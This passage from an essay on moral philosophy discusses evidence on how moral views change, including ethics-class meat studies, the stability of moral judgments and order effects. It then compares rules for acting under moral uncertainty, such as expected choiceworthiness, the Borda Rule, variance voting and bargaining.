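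The induction gives Ruth little guidance about hens, because it doesn't identify the errors. She might notice that past societies often ignored the interests of those who could not resist, and hens fit that pattern. But past societies also condemned harmless things, such as lending at interest, and someone could argue that concern for hens will one day seem similarly mistaken. The first pattern seems more relevant to me, since the hens would be the ones to suffer from a mistake, but it is only a reason to examine the question.

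Williams's second argument, which does not depend on history, is that there are many ways to be catastrophically wrong, for example about prisons, abortion, foreign wars, global poverty or animals. Suppose someone is 95% confident on each of 15 such issues that current practice is not a catastrophe. If the issues are independent, the chance that none of the 15 practices is a catastrophe is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

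The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising her confidence on each issue from 95% to 99% lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 54% to about 14%. The chance also depends on how the errors are related. At 95% confidence, it is 5% if her 15 judgments must be either all right or all wrong, and 75% if no two errors can occur together. Williams points out that some possible errors exclude each other, since a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also considers 15 issues and a 5% chance of error on each to be conservative figures. Even if he is too pessimistic, a person can be justifiably confident in each of her society's practices and much less confident in all of them together.

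Some errors may concern questions that nobody has asked. Williams suggests, for example, that each human brain might contain a second consciousness that has to obey the first, a possibility few of his readers will have considered. Ruth can reserve some credence for possibilities she has not thought of, but she cannot look for evidence about a particular one until somebody thinks of it. So besides precautions against known risks, such as giving up meat in case animals matter, Williams wants societies to make discoveries of every kind more quickly, even if this takes sacrifices comparable to those of a war. Such sacrifices make sense only if better arguments and evidence would change what people believe and do.

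## What does the evidence show about how moral views change?

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested whether teaching students a moral argument changes how they act. They chose the ethics of eating meat because campus receipts record what students buy. Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

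### Teaching students about meat

Researchers studied 1,143 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students discussed the article for 50 minutes and could also watch a video advocating vegetarianism. The other students did the same with an article and a video about giving to charity.

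About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% for those who had studied charity. The fall lasted at least several weeks and came from many students eating slightly less meat. Only one student's receipts suggested that they had become vegetarian.

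The trial had several weaknesses. The researchers could not assign all the students to groups at random, and they had usable receipts for fewer than half of them. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians. The researchers sent every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used it bought a vegetarian or vegan item. The matching percentages may not mean much, because too few students used the vouchers to rule out a difference of up to about six percentage points.

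*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a replication with 730 students in which only half saw the video and most of the assistants were not vegetarian. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between students who saw the video and those who didn't. Among the 113 students with receipts, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it hardly changed among 226 students who were not taking the classes. The fall was about as large for students with non-vegetarian assistants. The share fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the video and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, but the second fall was only just statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers looked only at purchases of at least $4.99.

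The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 economics students, some of whom learned how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet affects health. Among those who did, the share of lunches and dinners containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

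These experiments are good evidence that teaching can change moral opinions and behaviour, but they do not show that the arguments caused the change. Disgust at factory farms or a wish to fit in may also have influenced students. In the replication, students could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did so ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. In the first trial, a student's opinion of factory-farmed meat barely predicted what they bought (the correlation was −0.13, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect negative one).

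Arguments can also backfire. In the first trial, students who read Singer's case against spending on luxuries were less inclined to give them up than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that Singer's readers may have resented the challenge or better understood how much they would have to give up.

These studies do not show whether eating less meat was an improvement. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think eating less factory-farmed meat is better, but Ruth at thirty could have accepted all the results and still doubted that the students had improved. The students also read only one side of the case before their discussion, and an equally skilful article defending meat-eating might have moved them the other way.

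Long study of ethics does not obviously make people behave better either. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on many kinds of behaviour, including giving to charity, answering students' emails, staying in touch with their mothers and stealing library books. The ethicists behaved no better. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but they reported eating it about as often. One explanation is that ethicists conform to the behaviour of their colleagues, whatever they believe. Another is that any change philosophy made in them happened when they were students.

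### How stable are moral judgments?

If people often give different answers to the same moral question from one week to the next, a change of answer is weak evidence that they have learned anything. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 online participants, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could cause one person's death to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

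Participants changed their rating about half the time. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, from thinking that the person should act to thinking that they should not, or the reverse. This figure ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. These shifts averaged about three and a half points, so they were not just small changes near the middle.

The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, similar to what other researchers have found for questionnaires about general moral views. This suggests that dilemmas that set one moral concern against another do not produce unusually unstable answers. The two rounds do not show why people changed their answers. Some may have thought more about the dilemmas during the week, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that philosophers need not worry about changes that people make for good reasons.

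Ruth can partly guard against this sort of instability by asking herself the same question on different days. If her credence stays near 60% for months, the change from 10% was probably more than a passing mood. The change could still be drift, because a lasting view can have a cause unrelated to its truth.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read pairs of moral cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the comparison groups. In one case, Switch, someone can divert a runaway vehicle away from five people and towards one. In another, Push, someone can stop the vehicle only by pushing a person into its path. People who read Push first were more likely than those who read Switch first to rate the two acts alike, although the order has no bearing on whether either act is right.

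The philosophers' principles shifted too. Many philosophers defend the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing a death as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means to the same good would not be. Those who had read Push first were more likely to rate the cases alike and then reject the doctrine. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because the order in which someone meets the cases could influence the principle she ends up with, probably without her noticing.

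In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

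Researchers have also tested how wording affects people's choices. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. People tend to choose the safe programme when the question describes how many will be saved and the gamble when it describes how many will die, even though each programme's outcomes are the same under both wordings.

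Order and wording affected philosophers no less than the other academics. The effects were just as large among those who had to wait, those who said they already had a stable opinion, and those who claimed expertise on these issues. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed such findings.

These results are a good reason not to defer to a philosopher's first reaction to a puzzle. They are much weaker evidence about arguments that philosophers have worked on and criticised for years, because 15 seconds is too short for serious reflection. The puzzles are also unusually hard, and nobody has shown that the order of two questions can change a philosopher's view of slavery.

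Ruth could check for an order effect in her own reasoning. She began with a dog in a pig's crate, which appalled her, and then turned to pigs. If she had started with an ordinary pig farm and judged it acceptable, she might have been less troubled by the dog. She can make the comparison in both orders and give it less weight if the result depends on where she starts.

### How the views of whole societies change

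Pollsters have asked Americans some of the same moral questions for decades. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, Strimling and colleagues (2019) used 44 years of these polls, covering 74 issues, to test a model of how opinions change. In the model, arguments about harm and fairness appeal to both liberals and conservatives, whereas arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. The model predicts that a position will gain support in both groups if arguments about harm and fairness favour it over its opposite, and that it will gain support faster the more they favour it. The polls fitted these predictions well.

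This is some evidence that the content of moral arguments affects which views spread. But people may also find it easier to think of harm and fairness arguments for a position once it becomes popular. Even if the arguments caused the change, it was an improvement only if harm and fairness deserve more weight than the concerns they displaced, so a traditionalist could accept the whole model and see the change it explains as moral decline.

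Opinion in a society can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared these possibilities using survey data from Americans interviewed three times, two years apart. Suppose a man says no to a question in the first interview and yes in the second. If he has changed his mind, his third answer should be more likely to match his second than his first. If he has a settled opinion and his answers fluctuate around it, his third answer should be equally likely to match either.

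Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the results fitted settled opinions better. Most changes were temporary or were measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues. The study could have missed slow changes like Ruth's because four years is a short time, but it suggests that fewer adults permanently change their views than rising support for a cause would imply.

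This doesn't contradict Strimling and colleagues, because arguments could mostly affect people who are still forming their views. A generation that grew up hearing about the harm of discrimination might reject it even if its parents never changed their minds. But it may instead have absorbed its views from schools and friends without weighing any arguments, and polls of adults cannot distinguish between these explanations.

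Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries' values had moved further apart. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, although neighbouring countries became more alike. Huemer takes worldwide convergence on liberal values as evidence that they are true, and this finding makes his argument harder to defend. But the gap can grow even if every country becomes more tolerant. If tolerance rises from 40 to 80 points in one country and from 20 to 30 in another, the gap between them grows from 20 points to 50.

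### Does evolution limit the moral circle?

If morality evolved to serve competing groups, spreading moral concern much further may be very hard or even impossible. Sauer and colleagues call this view "evoconservatism" and associate it with Francis Fukuyama and Jonathan Haidt. Buchanan and Powell cite abolition and similar movements as evidence against it. They think people's moral psychology responds to their surroundings. When disease and violence are common, strangers may be dangerous and people tend to exclude them. In safer and healthier societies, people can be more inclusive with less risk.

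This is a convincing reply to the claim that expansion is impossible, but it gives less reason to think expansion will last. If inclusiveness depends on safety, a war or an epidemic could undo some of it. An evoconservative could also point out that more people support animal rights in principle than have stopped eating meat. The students in Riverside changed their habits slightly after a single class, which fits both the flexibility Buchanan and Powell describe and the resistance their opponents expect.

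There may also be ways around any limits that exist. A society can rely on institutions, such as markets, that do not require much concern for strangers. Some philosophers have instead proposed changing people biologically, citing evidence that the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting. But people could become more trusting without giving proper weight to others' interests, and it is hard to see how more trust would help animals such as hens.

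### Does moral reasoning cause moral progress?

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give moral reasoning a central place. They argue that people often make moral progress by noticing that they treat similar cases differently and revising one of their judgments, as Ruth did with pigs and dogs. Such revisions lead to progress when people also have accurate beliefs, for example about what women can do or how farmers treat animals.

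Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that nobody yet knows whether reasoning is a direct cause of moral progress, which would require many people to reason their way to better views. Reasoning could also be an indirect cause, if a few people reasoned well and everyone else followed because of law, fashion or admiration. Their criticism applies only to the claim that reasoning is a direct cause, which they think is what most authors have in mind.

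One way to support the claim is to show that reasoning is generally good at changing moral beliefs. Kumar and Campbell cite order effects as evidence. People who read Push before Switch rate the two cases more alike, perhaps because they have noticed that the cases do not differ in any relevant way. Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations for order effects, and that judgments about trolley cases may tell us little about racism or the status of women. The effect is also small. In the 2012 study, reading Push first changed the average rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas someone who comes to see slavery as unjust has reversed her view.

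Small effects of moral reasoning could add up. If each episode of reasoning moved someone half a point and the change lasted, eight episodes would take her from 2 to 6. But if half of her total shift faded before the next episode, she would never get more than one point from where she started. The total change therefore depends heavily on how often people reason about moral questions and how long the effects last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that measure either in everyday life.

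The experiments on meat partly fill this gap, since they concern a real moral issue and the effects lasted for weeks. But a teacher prompted the students to reason, so the experiments don't show how often people do so by themselves. It is also unclear how much of the change, if any, came from reasoning.

The other way to support the claim is to look at history. As racism and homophobia declined, better information became available and moral views improved. Kumar and Campbell think reasoning connects the two. Rehren and Blunden object that access to information is a poor measure of what people believe. The internet has made scientific information far easier to find, but average scientific knowledge has barely changed.

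They add that a trend in a population may not hold for the individuals in it. Suppose that over ten years, 30 of the 100 people in a village learn that gay couples make good parents, and 30 come to support gay marriage. Reasoning from the facts might explain the change if these are the same 30 people, but not if they are different people, and the village totals are identical either way.

Even if the same people changed both their factual belief and their moral view, they may have changed their moral view first. People who meet members of another group tend to be less prejudiced against them, but this could be partly because less prejudiced people are more willing to meet them. A third factor, such as education or rising prosperity, could also have changed both beliefs. And if the facts did change people's moral views, they may have done so by changing how people felt. Research suggests that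 contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and that knowledge of the other group matters less.

To show that reasoning caused a particular case of moral progress, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record their factual beliefs, when they reasoned about the issue, how their moral views changed, and other influences such as wealth and social pressure. No such records exist for abolition or any other historical case that Rehren and Blunden know of, so they consider this line of argument unworkable for now. They are more hopeful about studying how reasoning works in general, by testing directly whether noticing an inconsistency changes people's moral beliefs and whether the change lasts. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Uses and Abuses of Psychological Research in Moral Philosophy* (2025), Rehren goes further and suggests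 that philosophy that relies on empirical research may face a crisis.

Rehren and Blunden are right that the evidence that reasoning causes moral progress is weak, but they go too far when they say that it should not change anyone's credence at all. Moral views are more likely to improve with better access to the facts if reasoning causes moral progress than if it has no effect. Finding such a pattern should therefore raise our credence a little, even though other causes could explain it.

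They also ask how much progress reasoning is supposed to explain. If reasoning caused 10% of the decline in homophobia, it might count as an important cause, but probably not if it caused half a percent. Kumar and Campbell do not give a figure, so it is hard to say how much evidence they need.

An experiment could separate the effect of reasoning from some other causes of moral change. Researchers might give one group of students the facts about factory farms, a second group the same facts with a sound argument, and a third the same facts with an argument that contains a subtle mistake. If all three groups changed their views equally, the facts or the emotions they aroused would probably explain the change. If the second group changed more than the others and the difference lasted, that would be good evidence that people respond to the quality of an argument. But the researchers would first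 have to agree which argument was sound, and someone who thinks that hens do not matter might dispute their choice.

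## How should someone act while unsure which moral theory is right?

Ruth has to choose her next meal long before anyone runs that experiment. She must act on credences that may be mistaken, and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so.

MacAskill and colleagues test such rules on the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would cure Charlotte completely. It would also save Anne, but leave her with a disability and half the welfare of a healthy life. If Susan splits the vial, both will survive with slightly less than half of their full welfare. Susan is certain that she should produce as much welfare as possible, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a person's or not at all.

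| Option | Value if only human welfare counts | Value if chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Susan knows that splitting the vial is not the best option, whichever view is correct. Splitting it still seems sensible, because either alternative might be a terrible mistake.

### Following the favourite theory

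The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory one thinks most likely to be right. Many people seem to do this when they think of themselves as Kantians or libertarians and act accordingly. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the rule leads to consistent choices over time and never requires anyone to compare how much is at stake according to different theories.

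A related rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the act most likely to be right. Catholic theologians once debated similar rules for acts that might be wrong. Probabilists let people act on an opinion with respectable support even if the opposite was more probable, while probabiliorists required them to follow the more probable opinion.

Neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option would let Susan split the vial, since neither of her views ranks splitting first. Both rules also ignore how bad a mistake would be. Suppose someone is 51% confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% confident that it is a grave wrong. Both rules would require her to do it.

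My Favourite Theory also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Tracy has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. She can't decide exactly how much more, so she gives 1% to each of 98 versions. Under the rule, she should then follow utilitarianism, even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism imply that she shouldn't. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that if the 98 versions so obviously belong together, there must be a principled way of grouping them, which defenders of the rule could adopt. That reply is fair, but a rule that adds up credences avoids the problem entirely.

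### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill and colleagues favour a rule that takes account of both credence and stakes. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds the results:

Expected choiceworthiness of A = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

C(T₁) is the credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T₁. The best option is the one with the highest total. Giving the whole vial to Anne scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and giving it all to Charlotte scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Splitting the vial scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, so Susan should split it.

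The main argument for the rule is that it treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Decision theorists usually recommend maximising expected value when someone is unsure of the facts. Even if moral truths could not have been otherwise, a person can still assign probabilities to them, as they can to mathematical truths. If a bet pays $1 when the 1,000th digit of π is a 7, a person who has not worked out that digit should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for it.

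People may also not know whether their uncertainty is empirical or moral. When Ruth wonders whether hens matter morally, she may be unsure what hens feel, or unsure what a being must feel in order to matter. If these doubts called for different rules, she might have to find out which one she had before deciding what to eat, and it would be strange if her choice depended so much on that distinction.

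Rosenqvist (2024), in *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, describes neighbours who wanted to kill some friendly rats. Suppose they were 99.9% certain that rats have no moral standing. They would still have refused to put out poison with a 0.1% chance of killing a child. Rosenqvist thinks that killing a creature with a 0.1% chance of having moral standing is just as problematic as taking a 0.1% risk of killing a creature that has it. This seems right if the standing is the same in both cases, but a rat with moral standing might still matter much less than a child, so the neighbours' position is somewhat better than the comparison suggests.

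Critics also worry that the rule demands too much. Alice, who has £20 to spend, presumably has some credence in Peter Singer's view that failing to help the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child, so the rule might require her to give away much of her income. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this depends on how likely she finds Singer's view. When they wrote, saving a child's life through a malaria charity cost about $3,200. They think a person in a rich country should spend that much for even a one-in-ten chance of saving a child drowning in front of her, so Alice should give if her credence in Singer's view is at least 10%. They are much less sure that anyone must spend $3,200 on a one-in-a-hundred chance, so someone with a credence below 1% could perhaps keep the money.

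### The exchange rate between theories

Alice could use her judgments about risk to compare what was at stake under two theories. Susan's comparison was even easier, because her two views agree about the value of Anne's welfare. In other cases there are several ways to make such an *intertheoretic comparison*, and they can lead to opposite decisions.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Ruth's choice between chicken and a vegetarian meal. Suppose the chicken would give her 0.01 units of welfare and the vegetarian meal 0.001, and that eating chicken would reduce animal welfare by 1 unit. On a view they call Ordinary Morality, a unit of human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare, so the chicken scores 0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99 and the vegetarian meal scores 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

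Ruth also has some credence in equality, the view that human and animal welfare count the same. She can get from Ordinary Morality to equality by raising the value of a unit of animal welfare from 1 to 10,000. The chicken then scores 100 − 10,000 = −9,900, and the vegetarian meal still scores 10. Or she can lower the value of a unit of human welfare from 10,000 to 1. The chicken then scores 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, and the vegetarian meal scores 0.001.

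| Meal | Ordinary Morality | Equality, with animals raised | Equality, with humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

Let p be Ruth's credence in equality, with the rest in Ordinary Morality. If she raises the animals' value, the expected choiceworthiness of chicken is 99(1 − p) − 9,900p, or 99 − 9,999p. The vegetarian meal scores 10 whatever p is, so it scores higher than chicken when 99 − 9,999p is less than 10. This happens when p is greater than 89/9,999, or about 0.9%.

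If she lowers the humans, the chicken scores 99(1 − p) − 0.99p, or 99 − 99.99p. The vegetarian meal scores 10(1 − p) + 0.001p, or 10 − 9.999p, which is higher only when p is greater than 89/89.991, or about 98.9%.

Someone who was certain of equality would act the same way under either version, because every score on one is 10,000 times the corresponding score on the other. The versions differ only in how much is at stake compared with Ordinary Morality. Gustafsson compares this difference to an exchange rate between currencies.

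The exchange rate between the theories affects what Ruth should do more than the change in her credences over ten years. If we treat her credence that animals matter greatly as a credence that they matter as much as humans, it rose from 10% at thirty to 60% at forty. She should have avoided chicken at both ages if equality means raising animals to the value of humans, and eaten it at both if equality means lowering humans to the value of animals.

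MacAskill and colleagues think a person may reasonably have credence in either version, and that ordinary moral argument should largely settle the choice between them. Gustafsson doubts that any argument could help. The standard arguments for utilitarianism, for example, support a way of weighing options against one another but no particular size for the whole scale. The way Ruth changed her mind seems relevant, though, because she came to think that animal suffering was worse than she had believed, and did not come to think that human suffering was less bad. That favours raising the weight given to animals, although it does not give her an exact rate, and it would not help someone who had always been torn between the two views.

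MacAskill and colleagues show that agreement between two theories is not always enough to set an exchange rate between them. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. But if saving one person counts equally on both theories, the exchange rate depends on who is saved. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the patient is 16, the drug is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so the rate is 9 to 1. If the patient is 64, the drug is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so the rate is about 17 to 1.

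Ruth's table also leaves out some moral effects of the meal. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and if cows or sheep have fairly happy lives, some utilitarians would count that as a reason to buy meat. A vegetarian diet might also cost more. An extra $1.53 a week for forty years comes to about $3,200, which could have saved a child's life. So moral uncertainty does not quickly prove that everyone should be vegetarian, though MacAskill and colleagues think the argument against eating factory-farmed chicken is basically right.

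### Voting and bargaining

Other rules avoid exchange rates by treating theories like voters. Some theories require such a rule because they only rank options. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. But it seems meaningless to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

For theories like this, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda Rule, which comes from an old voting method. An option's score under a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. One multiplies each score by one's credence in that theory and adds the results.

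Suppose Julia is a judge who is confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. She could instead convict him, or order a retrial that would free him later with much less risk of a riot. She has some credence in utilitarianism, in common-sense morality and in a deontological theory that puts justice for the accused first.

| Verdict | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Deontology (31%) | Weighted total |
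|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Retrial | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Acquit | −2 | 0 | 2 | −0.08 |

Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict an innocent man, although she is 65% confident that this is the worst option. Under the Borda Rule she should order a retrial. Many experts on voting prefer methods that elect any option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because they can require someone who becomes more confident in a theory to switch to an option that the theory ranks lower.

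The Borda Rule is awkward too, because adding an option that nobody should choose can change which option it recommends. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a theory that ranks chicken above tofu and 40% confident in one that ranks tofu above chicken. With only these two dishes, the rule recommends chicken. If the restaurant adds a second tofu dish that both theories rank just below the first, chicken scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, while the better tofu dish scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the rule now recommends that tofu dish. Rosenqvist suggests a simpler approach, in which defenders of theories that only rank options must say more about the gaps between those options. That would help only if they could do so without turning their theories into different ones.

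*Variance voting* is for theories that measure how much better one option is than another, but whose units can't be compared across theories. It rescales each theory's scores so that they all have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then chooses the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. The aim is to give equal influence to theories held with equal credence.

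With only two options, this amounts to choosing the one more likely to be right, so Ruth should avoid chicken once her credence in equality passes 50%. It makes no difference whether she raises the animals' value or lowers the humans'. But the threshold depends on the list of options. If she adds the option of eating nothing, which scores 0 on every view, the threshold falls to about 49%. One could instead measure the variance over all possible options, but utilitarianism sets no limit on how good an option can be, so this works only if some options get less weight than others. Gustafsson considers the proposed weights ad hoc.

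The philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord have developed Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament. Ruth imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. If a bare majority decided everything, the 60 delegates for equality could ignore the other 40. Bostrom therefore proposed that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. The delegates for equality care most about how many chickens Ruth eats, and the others care most about her family, so the two sides might agree that she cooks no chicken at home but eats what her mother serves at Christmas.

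Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have made such negotiations precise, using the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. They start from a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the talks failed. The best option is the one that maximises

(gain on T₁)^C(T₁) × (gain on T₂)^C(T₂) × …

where each gain is the improvement over the disagreement point according to that theory.

Suppose a coin toss would decide whether Anne or Charlotte got the whole vial if Susan's two views could not agree. The toss is worth 25 if only human welfare counts and 75 if chimpanzee welfare counts equally. Splitting the vial improves on this by 24 on the first view and 23 on the second, whereas giving it all to Anne or all to Charlotte would be worse than the toss on one of the views. The two views would therefore agree to split it. Multiplying all the scores on one view by 1,000 would not change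 this, so Susan does not need an exchange rate between the views. But she does need a disagreement point, such as the coin toss, and it is unclear what that should be because there is no actual negotiation that could fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining.

### Fanaticism

Followers of Pythagoras reputedly refused to eat beans. Suppose Ruth has a credence of one in a million that eating beans is an offence worth minus one trillion on the scale of the chicken table. Eating a bean stew then has an expected choiceworthiness of minus one million, which is about a hundred times worse than eating chicken if equality is true and the animals are raised. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she should order the chicken.

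This is *fanaticism*, where a theory with tiny credence determines a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. If those stakes were infinite, any credence above zero would be enough.

One remedy is to ignore every theory below some threshold of credence. But someone could divide a credence of 1% among a hundred similar theories and then ignore them all. If the threshold were 1%, Rosenqvist's neighbours could also kill the rats without further thought, which may be the kind of carelessness that made moral uncertainty seem important.

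Another option is to limit how much influence a theory can have. Under variance voting, the theory about beans would have a weight of one in a million, however bad beans are according to it. But a difference in stakes is sometimes a good reason to act. Imagine a slaveholder in 1780 who is 90% confident that slavery is permissible and profitable, and 10% confident that it is a monstrous wrong. If his only options are to free his slaves or keep them, he should keep them under variance voting. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness at any reasonable exchange rate, he should free them. Bargaining may be a middle course, since Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

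Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes cause trouble even without moral uncertainty. If a stranger promises Ruth a trillion years of happiness for her purse, handing it over might have the higher expected value on a simple calculation. A good reason to refuse, such as a limit on how much value any outcome can have, might also justify eating the beans. Fanaticism is therefore a weak objection to taking moral uncertainty into account, but it is still a reason to distrust the calculation when a credence is tiny.

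Ruth's credence in the importance of animals is not minute. But suppose she divides her 60% credence in equality between its two versions. The vegetarian meal then wins even if only about 0.35 of the 60 percentage points go to the version that raises the value of animals. MacAskill and colleagues worry that relying on such a small credence comes close to fanaticism. That worry seems too cautious at 0.35%, since people fasten their seat belts against much smaller risks.

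### A series of choices

Eight years after defending My Favourite Theory, Gustafsson argued that it can lead someone to do worse by the standards of every theory she takes seriously. His argument applies to people who expect to learn more about morality.

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 50% in each of two theories, S and T. She is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she does not know which. Afterwards she will choose between a bold option and a cautious one. The cautious option is worth 4 on both theories. The bold option is worth 5 on whichever theory she then finds more likely and 1 on the other.

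1. Under My Favourite Theory, Ruth will choose the bold option whatever the paper says, since it is better on the theory she will then favour.
2. If S is true, the paper has a 60% chance of favouring S. The bold plan then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.
3. The plan of always being cautious has a value of 4.
4. The figures are the same if T is true.

Ruth can therefore be certain, before reading the paper, that the cautious plan has the higher expected value whichever theory is correct. She doesn't need to compare S with T to know this, because each calculation assumes that one of them is true. If the paper raises her credence in a theory by x, the bold plan is worth 3 + 4x, which is less than 4 whenever x is below a quarter.

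My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule and variance voting have the same result, because with two options they all favour whichever is better on the more credible theory. The problem also doesn't depend on the odd assumption that the paper determines which options Ruth will have, since Gustafsson gives a second case in which a coin toss determines them. In that case, with the same change in credence, following any of these rules has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, while always being cautious has a value of 6.

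Ruth could try to avoid this problem by choosing a plan before she reads the paper and sticking to it. The imaginary parliament could agree on the cautious plan in advance, since it is worth 4 to each side and a coin toss between their preferred plans would be worth only 3.7. But once Ruth had read the paper, one side would have 60 delegates and a reason to break the agreement. Gustafsson objects that someone who sticks to the old plan is ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no moment whose decisions should bind all later ones.

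Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as Ruth keeps the same exchange rate throughout. Gustafsson concludes that this may be the best approach even if the rate is arbitrary. This is a strong argument for having some rate, particularly for anyone who hopes to improve her moral views, but it doesn't show which one. Ruth could keep a rate that raises the value of animals and give up chicken, or keep one that lowers the value of humans and eat chicken until she was 99% sure that animals were her equals. Gustafsson also mentions that it may be irrational to be morally uncertain at all, but he admits that this wouldn't help an uncertain person, since it doesn't tell her what to be certain of.

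### Is moral uncertainty irrelevant?

Externalists, including Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden, would say that philosophers should not be looking for rules for acting under moral uncertainty. On their view, whether Ruth may eat chicken depends on how much hens actually matter, not on how much she believes they do. Hedden also raises the problem of finding exchange rates between the values that different moral theories assign. Without them, there may be no expected value to maximise.

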